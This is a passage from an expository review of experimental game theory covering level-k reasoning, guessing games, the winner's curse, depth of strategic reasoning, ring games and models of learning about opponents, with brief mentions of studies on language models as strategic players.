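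Only 25 of the 80 participants, or 31%, named 0 twice. The same people then played in pairs, where each named one number and was again paid based on its distance from the target. The best response in this version is half the number one expects from the other player, so 0 is no longer the best choice against every opponent. Of the 25 people who had solved the one-player game, 24 still named 0, although a number close to 9 would have earned the most against the participants as a whole. The solvers did not earn significantly more than the people who had failed the one-player game. Across all 80 participants, expected earnings rose with performance in the one-player game up to a point, then fell among the best performers.

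The solvers were nevertheless better at predicting. After the games, each participant spread 19 tokens over 20 ranges of numbers to show what they thought the 19 other people in the session had guessed. Solvers placed more tokens correctly and expected averages closer to the true one. Their own guesses were also closer to the best response to the beliefs they reported.

Solvers could have scored well on the token task without being good at reading others. Half of the 80 participants had named 0, so a solver only had to assume that others would think alike. A further test makes this explanation plausible. Forty participants also estimated the guesses of people who had played in pairs without trying the one-player game first. Those people's guesses had averaged about 14 points higher, but the estimates rose by only about 3. Solvers did not adjust their estimates significantly more than the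 other participants did.

Practising the one-player game first raised the share of people who chose 0 in the two-player game from 29% to 50%. The players who practised had learned nothing about their opponents' habits, though they knew that their opponents had practised too. Since beliefs differed so little between the two populations, most of the increase probably came from players understanding the rules better.

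### Predicting one's own earlier choices

Fragiadakis, Knoepfle and Niederle (2016), in *Who is Strategic?*, had people play against their own past selves. They asked 150 Stanford undergraduates to play 20 guessing games like those of Costa-Gomes and Crawford, in which each player has their own target and range of permitted numbers. The students received no feedback. They knew a second phase would follow, but not what it would involve.

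In the "Replicate" version, students saw the same games again and earned more the closer they came to their earlier guesses. In the "BestRespond" version, they took the other player's role against a computer that repeated their own earlier guess. They knew this, but the computer didn't show them the guess. Students saw each game again about 45 minutes after first playing it.

In the example from the previous section, a level-1 student in the first role names 350. The student only has to name 350 again to replicate this, but to best-respond has to work out that the computer will name 350 and multiply that by the second player's target of 1.5, which gives 525.

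The test would not work if students couldn't do this multiplication, or if they could simply remember 20 numbers. Fragiadakis and colleagues checked both possibilities. Ten students saw their own earlier guesses on the screen while responding to them, and another 20, outside the main group, responded to random numbers shown by the computer. Around 99% of the two groups' 600 answers were correct to within half a unit. The group of 20 then had to repeat their answers without seeing the numbers again. They got 3.9 out of 20 right on average, and none got 8.

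Using the first phase alone, Fragiadakis and colleagues assigned a student to a known type if at least 8 guesses were within half a unit of that type's predictions. Forty-five students, or 30%, met this criterion: 26 at levels 1 to 3, 15 equilibrium players, and 4 who eliminated some of the opponent's inferior guesses and treated the rest as random. To pass the second phase, a student again needed 8 correct answers out of 20.

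| Students who passed | Known types | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating their own guesses | 13 of 18 (72%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| Best-responding to their own guesses | 21 of 26 (81%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

The known types found it no harder to best-respond than to repeat their own guesses. The others found it much harder, which suggests that many of them had followed a rule of thumb. One student, in 19 of the 20 games, multiplied their own target by the midpoint of their own range. In the example, the first player has a target of 0.7 and a range of 300 to 500, so they would calculate 0.7 × 400 = 280 and name 300, the nearest permitted number. This rule is easy to repeat later, but it doesn't involve the opponent, so a person who uses it may not realize how useful it is to know that the computer will copy their guesses.

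No student took both tests, so the evidence for rules of thumb comes from comparing groups. We can't say that any particular student could repeat their guesses but not respond to them. Passing the BestRespond test also doesn't prove that a student predicted an opponent from the beginning. They may have followed a rule of thumb in the first phase and started thinking about the opponent only when the instructions for the second phase drew attention to it.

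Equilibrium players could also pass without predicting anything. Each player's equilibrium guess is the best response to the other's, so a student who had named the equilibrium in one role only had to solve the game again for the other role. Eight of the nine equilibrium players in this version passed, possibly in this way. The shortcut fails at level 1, where a student who applied the level-1 rule again in the second role would name 600 instead of 525. Of the 15 students at levels 1 to 3, 11 passed, which is better evidence that level-k players respond to a prediction. All six at levels 2 and 3 passed, but only five of the nine at level 1 did.

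Fragiadakis and colleagues also looked for a rule shared by the 28 students who passed one of the tests without matching a known type. They compared every student's guesses with everyone else's, and with the best responses to everyone else's. They found no close match for most of the 28. These students seem to follow many different rules of their own, and no single new model is likely to describe as many people as level-k does.

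### Why people don't act on their stated beliefs

Researchers can also study prediction by asking players what they expect, but players' choices may not match their answers. In the experiment by Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), mentioned in the previous section, people stated beliefs like those of level-2 players but mostly chose like level-1 players. Only 52% of the choices were best responses to the stated beliefs, compared with the 33% expected from picking at random among the three options.

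Wolff and Folli's *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* lists similar figures from other experiments. Pedro Rey-Biel found that players chose best responses 65 to 69% of the time in simpler three-option games. Two experiments with two-option games found rates of 75% and 89%, but choosing at random would give 50% in those games.

This could mean that people state a belief and then fail to work out the best response to it. Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010) point out in *Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?* that it could also mean people form one belief when they choose and a different one when asked. People are failing to solve a problem only in the first case.

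Wolff and Folli argue that beliefs are often unstable. Someone might accept a bet on their football team in the belief that it has a 60% chance of winning, then remember an injured player on the way home and put the chance at 33%, without having learned anything new. In Wolff and Folli's model, people have a range of probabilities in mind and draw one from it whenever they need a belief. A person can therefore choose sensibly based on one draw and report another.

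In Wolff and Folli's main experiment, 55 people repeatedly chose one of four boxes and could win 7 euros if a randomly selected earlier player had chosen a different box. Before choosing, they saw between 0 and 360 of the earlier players' choices. Participants chose the best response to their stated beliefs about 68% of the time, and seeing more choices did not raise this rate. Wolff and Folli argue that this is because information that contradicts a person's first idea can make them less certain. In a later experiment, they asked participants to state the same belief twice, seven seconds apart and with no new information, and participants often gave different answers.

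This is good evidence that some of the mismatch comes from unstable beliefs, but it doesn't fully explain Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's result. If people drew both beliefs from the same range, their stated beliefs should sometimes be more sophisticated than the beliefs behind their choices and sometimes less. In that experiment, most of the stated beliefs were more sophisticated. Perhaps asking people directly about their opponent prompts them to think about the opponent when they otherwise might not have.

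### The winner's curse

Economists have long argued about whether mistaken beliefs about other bidders explain a costly error in auctions. Suppose several oil companies bid for a drilling site that is worth the same to all of them, and each estimates its value separately. The company with the highest estimate tends to win, and the highest estimate is usually too high. Bidders who don't allow for this lose money when they win, which is called the *winner's curse*. They may misjudge how the others bid, or they may fail at *conditional reasoning*, which here means asking what the site would be worth if their bid turned out to be the highest.

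Gary Charness and Dan Levin (2009) tested this with a game about buying a company in which a computer replaced the human seller. In the standard version, the company is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and one and a half times as much to the buyer. Only the owner knows the value, and the owner accepts any bid that covers it. A bid of 60 succeeds only if the company is worth 60 or less to the owner. On average it is then worth 30 to the owner and 45 to the buyer, who has paid 60. Every bid above 0 loses money on average, so the buyer should bid 0. Charness and Levin's participants overbid even though they had no human seller to misjudge.

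Ivanov and colleagues, including Levin, saw gaps in this argument. The experiment had no human opponents for comparison, and people may think differently when they face a person. Buying a company also differs from bidding in an auction. They therefore chose an auction with an unusually simple solution. Two bidders each privately receive a signal, a whole number from 0 to 10, and the item is worth the higher of the two signals to both. The higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid.

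The solution is to bid one's own signal. The item is worth at least that much, so bidding less can only mean missing a profitable purchase. Bidding more never gains anything against an opponent who never bids below their own signal. Suppose a bidder with a signal of 4 bids 7. The extra 3 makes a difference only if the other bid is between 4 and 7. If the other bidder has a signal of 5 and bids 6.50, the first bidder wins and pays 6.50 for an item worth 5. If the other bidder has a signal of 6 and bids 6, the first bidder wins and breaks even.

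Mistaken beliefs could still lead to overbidding. A level-1 bidder thinks the opponent bids at random, and so believes that winning gives no information about the opponent's signal. If this bidder's signal is 4, the item is worth 4 when the other signal is between 0 and 4, and otherwise it is worth the other signal. The bidder offers the expected value, which is (5 × 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10)/11, or 5.91. For a signal of x, the bid is (x² + x + 110)/22.

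*Cursed equilibrium*, a model by Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin, leads to much the same bids. Players in this model know how often others make each bid but underestimate how closely those bids depend on signals. In the extreme case, they ignore the connection. A supplement by Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015) shows that they then bid within about a cent of the expected value, as level-1 players do. We therefore can't infer from bids alone which mistaken belief a person holds.

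Ivanov and colleagues had 62 students bid once for each possible signal against other students. Each student then bid against a computer that used that student's earlier bids, much as in the later guessing-game experiment. A student who had overbid for every signal would do best against the computer by bidding the signal. Even a student who couldn't recall the exact bids should have bid closer to the signal than before.

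Of the 25 students who usually overbid in the first part, 14 still did so in the second, and only six switched to bidding their signal or less. These 14 showed no sign of lowering their bids. Only 23% of their bids in the second part were best responses, which cost them about $2.80 each on average. Another 46 students could see their earlier bids while bidding against them, and 10 of the 18 overbidders in that group also continued. For a third group, the experimenters ruled out bids below the signal, so nobody could justify overbidding by expecting low bids from others, but the average size of the overbids hardly changed.

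Ivanov and colleagues concluded that beliefs probably don't cause the winner's curse, though they allowed for some exceptions. People might follow a fixed rule, such as bidding the item's expected value given their own signal, which happens to match a level-1 player's choices. They might also fail in every version to see how bids depend on signals, or see this but not account for what winning implies.

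Costa-Gomes and Shimoji (2015), in *A Comment on "Can Relaxation of Beliefs Rationalize the Winner's Curse?"*, replied that this conclusion misuses the theory and that models based on beliefs are compatible with some of the observations. One of their objections is that a person facing a known computer program is making a decision alone, so concepts from game theory don't apply. Level-k and cursed equilibrium describe beliefs about other people, but here the person already knows how the program bids, so poor choices against it can't directly refute those models.

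I'd be wrong to treat this objection as settling the matter, because a best response to a known strategy is still a best response.

The level-k explanation assumes that bidders can work out the best response to whatever they believe their opponent will do. If they can't do so when their opponent's bids are on the screen, they probably didn't do so when they had to guess those bids.

In the guessing games, by contrast, students who saw the opponent's number responded almost perfectly, but the response there takes only one multiplication. In the auction, a bidder has to consider every signal the opponent might have, find the bid that goes with each, and work out what the item would be worth in the cases where their own bid wins. A person may therefore be able to predict an opponent without knowing how to use the prediction.

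### Measuring the two difficulties together

Koch and Penczynski (2017), in *The Winner's Curse*, varied the two difficulties independently. In their auction, two bidders receive signals that are 6 points apart, and the item's value lies exactly halfway between them. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid. A bidder with a signal of 125 knows that the other signal is 119 or 131, so the item is worth either 122 or 128. If both bidders bid the same amount below their signals, the one with the higher signal wins, so the bidder with 125 wins only when the item is worth 122. A bidder who overlooks this will value the item at 125, the average of the two possible values.

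Koch and Penczynski then rewrote the game's rules to state this consequence openly. Both players learn that the item is worth 122 or 128. If their bids are less than 6 apart, each has an even chance of winning, and the item is worth 122. If one player bids at least 6 more than the other, that player wins, and the item is equally likely to be worth 122 or 128. The best responses and equilibria are the same as in the auction, but players no longer need conditional reasoning to find them.

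In some versions the opponent was a computer with a simple strategy that the players knew, which removed the need to form a belief. Koch and Penczynski measured how far bids were from equilibrium on a scale where 0 is equilibrium play and 1 is random play:

| | Known computer opponent | Human opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Rules state what winning implies | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Players must work it out | 0.47 | 0.81 |

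Conditional reasoning alone adds 0.18 and forming a belief alone adds 0.20, so the two difficulties are about equally large. Together they add 0.52, well above the 0.38 sum of their separate effects. This helps explain why level-k models do well in guessing games and poorly in common-value auctions, where players face both difficulties at once.

Solving a game and predicting other players are separate but related skills. A player can solve a game without predicting anyone, as the Berlin solvers did when they named 0 against opponents who mostly hadn't solved it. Prediction is harder to use on its own, because a player who knows what the opponent will do must still work out how to respond. That can be as easy as multiplying by 1.5, or so hard that people fail even when shown the opponent's whole strategy. Players who predict others by imagining themselves in the same position must also understand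 that position first. A poor result in a difficult game is therefore weak evidence that a player is bad at predicting people.

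## Do people stop reasoning because they cannot go further or because they expect others to stop?

A student who asks for 18 shekels in the 11–20 game has gone two steps down from 20. They may be unable to follow the argument any further, or they may be able to follow it all the way to 11 but expect most people to ask for 19. We can't tell from the request alone whether the student has reached a limit or has judged that the others would stop after a few steps. That judgement would have been correct among Arad and Rubinstein's students.

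In its basic form, the level-k model assumes that people stop because they expect others to stop, since a player's level depends only on what they believe about others. The two explanations predict different behavior when the opponent changes. If the students learn that they will face a game theorist, those who stopped because they expected others to stop can ask for less, but those who had reached their limit have no further steps to take.

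Asking people how deeply they can think is unreliable. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023) warn in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?* that the question may prompt people to take steps of reasoning they wouldn't otherwise have taken. Experimenters have instead changed the opponent, the stakes or the game, and compared people's choices.

### Changing the opponent and the stakes

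Agranov, Potamites, Schotter and colleagues (2012), in *Beliefs and Endogenous Cognitive Levels*, changed what people believed about their opponents' sophistication in the two-thirds game, and the average number of steps of reasoning changed as well. People already at their limit couldn't have taken more steps against cleverer opponents, so some of them must have been able to reason further than they first did. Failing to adjust is weaker evidence that a person is at their limit, because they may not expect the new opponents to play any differently.

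Alaoui and Penta (2016), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, offer a model in which both ability and beliefs matter. Each further step of reasoning has a mental cost, c(k), and a value, v(k), which depends on how much is at stake in the game. A player continues until the next step costs more than it is worth. The player's *cognitive bound* is therefore the smallest k for which

c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1)

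The player looks only one step ahead, because they can't know what they haven't thought of yet. Each step needn't take more effort than the last. Someone who notices the pattern in the 11–20 game after three steps can continue to 11 with almost no effort, so a small increase in the stakes might lead them to reason to the end instead of stopping after two steps.

The bound describes what a player understands, which may be more than they use. Suppose a player has a bound of K and expects the opponent to be capable of m steps. If the two agree about each other's abilities, the player chooses at level

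min(K, m + 1)

A player with a bound of 4 plays at level 2 and asks for 18 if they expect the opponent to take one step. If they expect six steps, they play at level 4 and ask for 16, and we can infer their limit only from this second request.

A player's choice can also depend on what the opponent thinks of them. Suppose a player with a bound of 5 faces someone capable of three steps, and so asks for 16. If the player learns that this opponent takes them for a beginner who stops after one step, the player should expect the opponent to play at level 2, and should therefore ask for 17 instead.

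Alaoui and Penta tested these predictions on 120 students in Barcelona. They added a bonus of 10 tokens for a tie to the 11–20 game, so that 11 became the best response to 11 and the chain of reasoning ended there instead of returning to 20. They labelled students "math and sciences" or "humanities" by degree in half the sessions, and "high" or "low" by test score in the other half. Students played against someone with their own label and against someone with the other label. In a third condition, a science student might play against a number that a humanities student had chosen for a game with another humanities student, so the opponent had no reason to expect a science student.

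Students took more steps when they believed their opponents were more sophisticated and when the bonus for undercutting was larger. The results of the third condition also fitted the model. The opponent's label mattered more when the bonus was small, perhaps because a large bonus leads people to expect even weaker opponents to think more.

The result for higher stakes has another possible explanation, because a larger bonus can change a player's choice without making them think harder. Suppose a player thinks the other has a 30% chance of asking for 20, 35% for 19, 20% for 18 and 15% for 17. With a bonus of 20 tokens, a request of 19 earns 28.5 on average and a request of 18 earns 27. With a bonus of 80, 19 earns 46.5 and 18 earns 48, so the player goes one step lower with the same beliefs. The labels are a cleaner test, because they leave the payoffs unchanged.

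*Reasoning about Others' Reasoning* (Alaoui, Janezic and Penta, 2020) used a tutorial to separate the two explanations. The tutorial takes players through the game's chain of reasoning, so if they still choose at a low level, it can't be because they don't understand the later steps. The study found that a player's own limit interacts with how they reason about the opponent's reasoning. The formula above allows for this, since a player with a bound of 4 can't picture an opponent taking six steps and treats that opponent as taking three. The two explanations aren't entirely separate, because a player's ability affects what they can believe about the opponent.

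Language models also don't always reason as deeply as they can. *LLMs as Strategic Agents* (2025) reports that leading models of the time could best-respond at a depth the experimenters set, but limited their own depth when none was set. The models also expected human opponents to behave differently from artificial ones.

### Ring games

Terri Kneeland's *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (2015) introduced *ring games*, in which each player's payoff depends on only one other player's choice. In a ring of four, the second player's payoff depends on the first's choice, the third's on the second's, the fourth's on the third's, and the first's on the fourth's. The first player has a dominant strategy, so they don't need to predict anyone. The second has to predict the first, the third has to predict what the second expects of the first, and so on. Each participant plays in every position,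 so their choices show how many steps around the ring they reason.

Kneeland found that 93% of participants were rational, meaning they best-responded to some belief. About 71% also believed that others were rational, 44% believed that others believed this too, and 22% went at least one step further. These figures measure how many levels of rationality people assume, but they don't explain why people stop.

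Friedenberg and Kneeland address that question by distinguishing rational players from players who merely have some method. Suppose Ann and Bob play two games, each with options a, b, c and d. In the first game, a is always best for Ann, and in the second d is. The experimenters have only relabelled her options. Bob's payoffs are the same in both games:

| | Ann chooses a | Ann chooses b | Ann chooses c | Ann chooses d |
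|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob chooses a | 8 | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| Bob chooses b | 16 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Bob chooses c | 15 | 17 | 4 | 4 |
| Bob chooses d | 14 | 6 | 20 | 10 |

If Bob is sure that Ann is rational, he expects her to choose a in the first game and d in the second, so he chooses b and then a. If he thinks she chooses without any method, he has no reason to expect her choice to change between games, so he makes the same choice in both.

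Bob may also think that Ann has a method but be unsure whether it is rational. Suppose he gives an 80% chance to her being rational and a 20% chance to her picking whichever option could pay her exactly 6, because 6 is her lucky number. Her lucky option is c in the first game and a in the second. Bob's best choice in the first game is then d, which earns him 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 20 = 15.2 on average, against 13.2 for b. His best choice in the second game is a. He has thought about how Ann's payoffs affect her choice without assuming that she is rational, so an inability to think about her reasoning can't be why he stopped short of that assumption.

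*Bounded Reasoning*, an earlier draft by Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016), proposed that people may be unwilling to assume others are rational for as many steps as they can reason. Friedenberg and Kneeland tested this with a four-player version of the games and 295 undergraduates. Of the 267 they could classify, 159 (60%) reasoned about others' methods further than they assumed rationality. Half the students reasoned about methods all the way to the fourth position, but nearly half did not assume that anyone else was rational.

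This caution often raised expected earnings. Among the students who reasoned all the way around, the 44 who assumed rationality throughout had solved the whole problem, but they could expect to earn only £13.31 against participants' actual choices, less than any other group. Those who stopped assuming rationality earlier could expect £14.61.

Careless choices could inflate the 60% figure, because a student who picks different options in the two games for no reason looks as if they were responding to a neighbour's payoffs. To check, Friedenberg and Kneeland gave some of the students games with the first player's payoffs rearranged again, leaving the rational solution and everyone else's payoffs unchanged. If departures from the solution were only mistakes, they should have been the same in both versions, but the gap appeared in 67% of students in one version and 51% in the other. Mistakes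 therefore can't explain all the departures, although they may still explain how some of the 159 students were classified.

About 88% of students chose as if they believed others either were rational or followed a simple rule, such as choosing the option with the highest possible payoff, the highest minimum or the highest total.

### What people expect of strangers

Players who know nothing about an opponent still have to expect something of them. Psychologists have studied these default expectations with short games in which players take turns. Suppose there are four boxes in a row, and each splits 5 dollars between Ann and Bob:

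| Box | Ann receives | Bob receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |

Ann can stop at the first box, where she gets 3 dollars, or move on to the second. Bob can then stop there or move on to the third, where Ann can stop or move to the last. She would move, because she gets 1 dollar in the third box and 4 in the last. A short-sighted Bob compares his 3 dollars in the second box with his 4 in the third and moves on. Ann then moves to the last box and gets her 4 dollars. If Bob thinks ahead, he sees that he would end up with only 1 dollar, so he stops at the second box and Ann gets 2. Ann should therefore move on at the start if she expects a short-sighted opponent, and stop at the first box if she expects one who thinks ahead.

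Hedden and Zhang (2002), in *What Do You Think I Think You Think?*, used three-move games of this kind and found that people mostly began by assuming the opponent would compare only the immediate payoffs. Goodie, Doshi and Young (2012), in *Levels of Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Competitive Games*, used simpler games where one player's gain was the other's loss, and found that more of their participants began by expecting the opponent to think ahead.

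The contrast suggests that people don't have one fixed opinion of strangers. In a competitive game like the example, Ann needs to remember only one number per box, since Bob wants her to have as little as possible. When payoffs are unrelated, she has to keep track of twice as many numbers and two separate goals. She may then expect less of Bob partly because of her own limits, since it is harder for her to work out what he would do if he thought ahead.

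Zhang has continued to work with these three-move games. According to UC Irvine's *Reflexive Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Games* (2019), Zhang proposes that people build models of their opponents from experience and context, and that departures from theory come from those models. On this view, people are good at turning a prediction into a choice. That is plausible with four boxes, but the auction experiments showed that it isn't always true.

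People expect more of some kinds of opponent. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), 72 people played guessing games against other people and against language models. Participants chose lower numbers against the language models, and more of them chose 0. Most of the difference came from participants who had shown strong strategic reasoning on other tasks, for instance by choosing 0 in a two-player contest and best-responding to beliefs the experimenters gave them.

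### Is depth a stable trait?

If depth of reasoning depended mainly on ability, clever people should reason more deeply, and the same people should do so in every game. The first prediction has decent support. Terence Burnham and colleagues (2009) gave people a 20-minute intelligence test and a guessing game. High scorers guessed considerably closer to the equilibrium, while low scorers' guesses averaged close to 50.

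Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, found that people with higher cognitive ability chose numbers closer to equilibrium in a repeated guessing game and earned more. They estimated that these players reasoned at higher levels on average. The more able players also raised their level when their opponents were more able, but the less able players didn't respond to their opponents' ability. Alaoui and Penta's model offers a natural explanation, because in it an opponent's sophistication makes no difference to players who are already at their limit.

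The second prediction has less support. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, had the same people play two families of games. Four were "undercutting games", in which players chose from a table of payoffs and higher-level players picked lower numbers. The other six were two-person guessing games from Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment. People's levels were moderately consistent across the undercutting games but virtually uncorrelated across the guessing games. Even the ranking of players was unstable, so someone who reasoned more deeply than another player in one guessing game might well reason less deeply in the next.

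Georganas and colleagues also gave their participants short quizzes on strategic reasoning and general intelligence. The scores mostly did not predict levels in either family of games. Each participant played against a random opponent, against the person with the best quiz scores and against the person with the worst. Some chose differently against the best scorer, but neither participants' own quiz scores nor their levels predicted who would.

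These results don't necessarily contradict Gill and Prowse. Ability can raise a group's average level but still be a poor predictor of what one person will do in a single game. Gill and Prowse's participants also played repeatedly and learned from the results, whereas a level estimated from one choice is quite noisy. In an earlier analysis of 22 games, Chong and colleagues (2005) averaged each person's level over many games. A person's average in the first half explained 37% of the variation in the second half.

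But noise may not fully explain behaviour in the guessing games. Georganas and colleagues changed the payoffs in one game so that players had a dominant strategy. Behaviour hardly changed, and very few players chose the dominant strategy. People who were best-responding to a belief should have noticed the difference. Georganas and colleagues suggest that people have several rules of thumb, including level-k reasoning, which some games bring out and others don't. Their participants matched level-k predictions exactly much less often than Costa-Gomes and Crawford's had. The earlier experiment used longer instructions and made people practise best responses first, which may have prompted them to reason that way.

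Experience and expectations can matter even when measured ability is similar. In *Depth of reasoning in the 11-20 game*, Acikgoz and colleagues compared financial professionals with students. The two groups did about equally well on a test of resisting tempting but wrong answers, yet the professionals chose lower numbers. Students who scored higher on the test tended to choose higher numbers, perhaps because they expected little reasoning from the others. If the number directly measured ability, these students would probably have chosen lower ones.

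### Opponents who are rational but hard to predict

In a level-k model, players always think they are one step ahead of their opponents, so the model leaves out anyone who suspects that the opponent is cleverer. Alaoui and Penta's players can suspect this, but they then play at their own limit, as if the opponent were just below it. *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?* (Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland, 2021) considers a different response, in which a player may believe that the opponent is rational and still have no idea what the opponent will do. One participant complained, "my head is hurting from this back-and-forth thinking ad infinitum".

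Their experiment compares how much people value two games. In the smaller game, Bob has a dominant strategy. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell:

| Smaller game | Bob chooses A | Bob chooses B | Bob chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses a | 0, 6 | 12, 3 | 11, 4 |
| Ann chooses b | 5, 15 | 13, 8 | 0, 13 |
| Ann chooses c | 12, 10 | 8, 9 | 0, 9 |

Bob does best by choosing A, whatever Ann chooses. If she believes he is rational, she can choose c and count on 12 dollars without knowing anything else about how he thinks.

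| Larger game | Bob chooses A | Bob chooses B | Bob chooses C | Bob chooses D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses a | 0, 12 | 12, 14 | 13, 12 | 11, 8 |
| Ann chooses b | 4, 0 | 14, 0 | 0, 16 | 6, 4 |
| Ann chooses c | 10, 16 | 0, 5 | 11, 0 | 12, 0 |
| Ann chooses d | 13, 7 | 8, 11 | 6, 10 | 0, 12 |

If Bob uses level-k reasoning from a random starting point, he chooses B or C at every level above 0. Ann can then get at least 12 by choosing a, and she can get 13 or 14 if she predicts him correctly. So the larger game should be worth more to her than the smaller one.

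But rationality alone doesn't rule out A or D. Bob would choose A if he expected c from Ann, and she would choose c if she expected D from him. He would choose D if he expected d, and she would choose d if she expected A. If Ann can't rule out this chain of beliefs, she can't rule out getting 0 from a, so she may prefer the certain 12 dollars in the smaller game.

Halevy and colleagues had 235 students choose an action in each game against an undergraduate and against an economics PhD student. The students then chose between playing each game and taking various sums of money, which showed how much they valued each game. Excluding students whose valuations made no sense or who seemed to hold very odd beliefs left 322 comparisons from 161 students. In 53% of these, the student valued the smaller game at least as highly as the larger one, which no level-k or cognitive hierarchy player should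 do.

Some students chose c in the smaller game and valued it at almost exactly 12 dollars, which implies that they trusted the opponent to be rational. Among the 177 such comparisons, 113, or 64%, favored the smaller game or valued the two equally. This is a percentage of comparisons, and most students contributed more than one to the full data. A preference for small games doesn't seem to explain the result. The students also valued two other games of the same size in which Bob had no dominant strategy. When Halevy and colleagues excluded from the full data any comparisons in which a student valued all three small games equally, 49% still went against the level-k prediction.

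It is less clear that these students couldn't model their opponents. Suppose Ann expects Bob to choose C in the larger game but gives A a 10% chance. Her best choice is a, which is worth $11.70 on average (0.9 × $13). She would prefer the smaller game, even though she has a definite prediction that she only slightly doubts. In the January 2025 version, Halevy and colleagues write more cautiously that the behaviour could reveal a belief that "lies outside the iterative reasoning model".

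Students retreated to the smaller game less often against PhD students than against undergraduates, the opposite of what we would expect if they did so because they feared a cleverer opponent. In the 2021 draft, 12% retreated against PhD students alone, compared with 18% against undergraduates alone. In a supplement that Halevy and colleagues dated September 2025, which covers all 235 participants without exclusions, the figures were 12% and 21%, and 55% of all comparisons went against the level-k prediction. Many people seem to value a predictable opponent, but these results give little reason to think that they find cleverer opponents harder to predict.

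## How can a player work out how deeply an opponent is thinking?

A player who meets a stranger once can only guess how the stranger reasons. If they play again, the player can learn from each of the stranger's moves. Researchers have proposed several rules for doing this, which differ mainly in how detailed a model of the opponent they use.

### Rewards, frequencies and influence

*Reward learning* leaves the opponent out. In rock-paper-scissors, Ann keeps a value V(a) for each of her own moves. After each round, she adjusts the value of the move she made towards the reward R that it earned:

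V(a) ← V(a) + η × (R − V(a))

The arrow means "becomes", and η is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose η is 0.3 and all the values start at 0. If Ann shows paper and wins a point, the value of paper rises to 0.3. If she instead shows rock and ties, no value changes, even though she saw Bob show rock and could have worked out that paper would have won.

*Fictitious play* uses that information. Ann keeps a probability p(b) for each of Bob's moves and best-responds to these probabilities. After each round she updates them:

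p(b) ← p(b) + η × (I(b) − p(b))

Here I(b) is 1 for the move Bob made and 0 for the other two. If Ann starts with a probability of one third for each move and Bob plays rock, her probability for rock rises to 0.53 and the others fall to 0.23. Her best response is paper, which has an expected payoff of 0.30. This version of fictitious play gives recent moves more weight, while the original counts all past moves equally.

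Fictitious play is limited because it treats Bob's habits as independent of what Ann does, when he may be counting her moves too. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, describe this as a moving target, since a player is learning to respond to someone who is also learning. With a higher learning rate, Ann forgets Bob's old habits sooner, but she still notices a change only after he has made it.

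With *influence learning*, a player anticipates how their own actions will change the opponent's behavior. The review *The social brain* explains that the name refers to this influence. Hampton, Bossaerts and O'Doherty developed the model and used it to study the inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee earns something by working when the employer inspects or by shirking when the employer doesn't, and otherwise earns nothing. The employer wants to inspect only when the employee shirks.

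Let p be the employee's probability that the employer will not inspect. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, give the update as

p ← p + η × (N − p) + κ × (W − w)

N is 1 if the employer has just skipped the inspection and 0 otherwise. W is 1 if the employee has just worked and 0 otherwise, and w is the employee's estimate of how likely the employer thought the employee was to work. The employee infers w from p, because an employer who is likely to skip the inspection probably expects the employee to work. With the payoffs in this version, a p of 0.5 implies a w of 0.2.

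Suppose p is 0.5, both η and κ are 0.3, and the employee works while the employer inspects. The first correction lowers p to 0.35. Someone using fictitious play would stop there, expect another inspection and work again. An influence learner then adds 0.3 × (1 − 0.2), or 0.24, because the employer has just seen the employee working and has less reason to inspect next time. This raises p to 0.59, so the influence learner shirks. If κ is 0, the influence learner's rule is the same as fictitious play.

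But the employee makes this second correction against every employer, even one who decides by tossing a coin. To avoid correcting for an influence that isn't there, a player has to work out whether the opponent is responding to them at all.

### A probability for each level

Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026), in *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, propose a model in which the player keeps a probability for each level the opponent might be at. The model needs a level 0 suited to repeated play, so they assume that a level-0 player tends to repeat the action they have played most often recently. They chose this rule because it matched people's behaviour better than reward-based rules did.

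Suppose Ann and Bob have both shown mostly rock so far. The level-k steps then lead to these predictions:

| Bob's level | How Bob reasons | Likely move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | He repeats his own habit | Rock |
| 1 | He expects Ann to repeat her rock | Paper |
| 2 | He expects Ann to counter his rock with paper | Scissors |
| 3 | He expects Ann to foresee paper from him and show scissors | Rock |

Ann updates her belief B(k) that Bob is at level k using Bayes' rule. She multiplies the old probability of each level by the probability that a player at that level would have made the move she saw, then rescales the results to add to 1:

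B(k) ← P(move | k) × B(k) / Σ P(move | j) × B(j), summing over all levels j that she considers

For simplicity, suppose Ann thinks Bob is at either level 1 or level 2, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. She thinks people make the move that fits their level with probability 0.8 and each of the other moves with probability 0.1. Bob plays scissors twice, and their earlier records are long enough that these two rounds don't change the predictions.

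A level-2 player is eight times as likely as a level-1 player to play scissors in each round. After one round of scissors, the odds are 8 to 1 in favor of level 2, a probability of 0.889. After two, they are 64 to 1, a probability of 64/65, or 0.985.

Ann shouldn't respond as if she were certain of Bob's level or of his next move. She weights each level's prediction by her belief in that level:

- Scissors: 0.985 × 0.8 + 0.015 × 0.1 = 0.789
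- Paper: 0.985 × 0.1 + 0.015 × 0.8 = 0.111
- Rock: 0.1, since it has this probability at both levels

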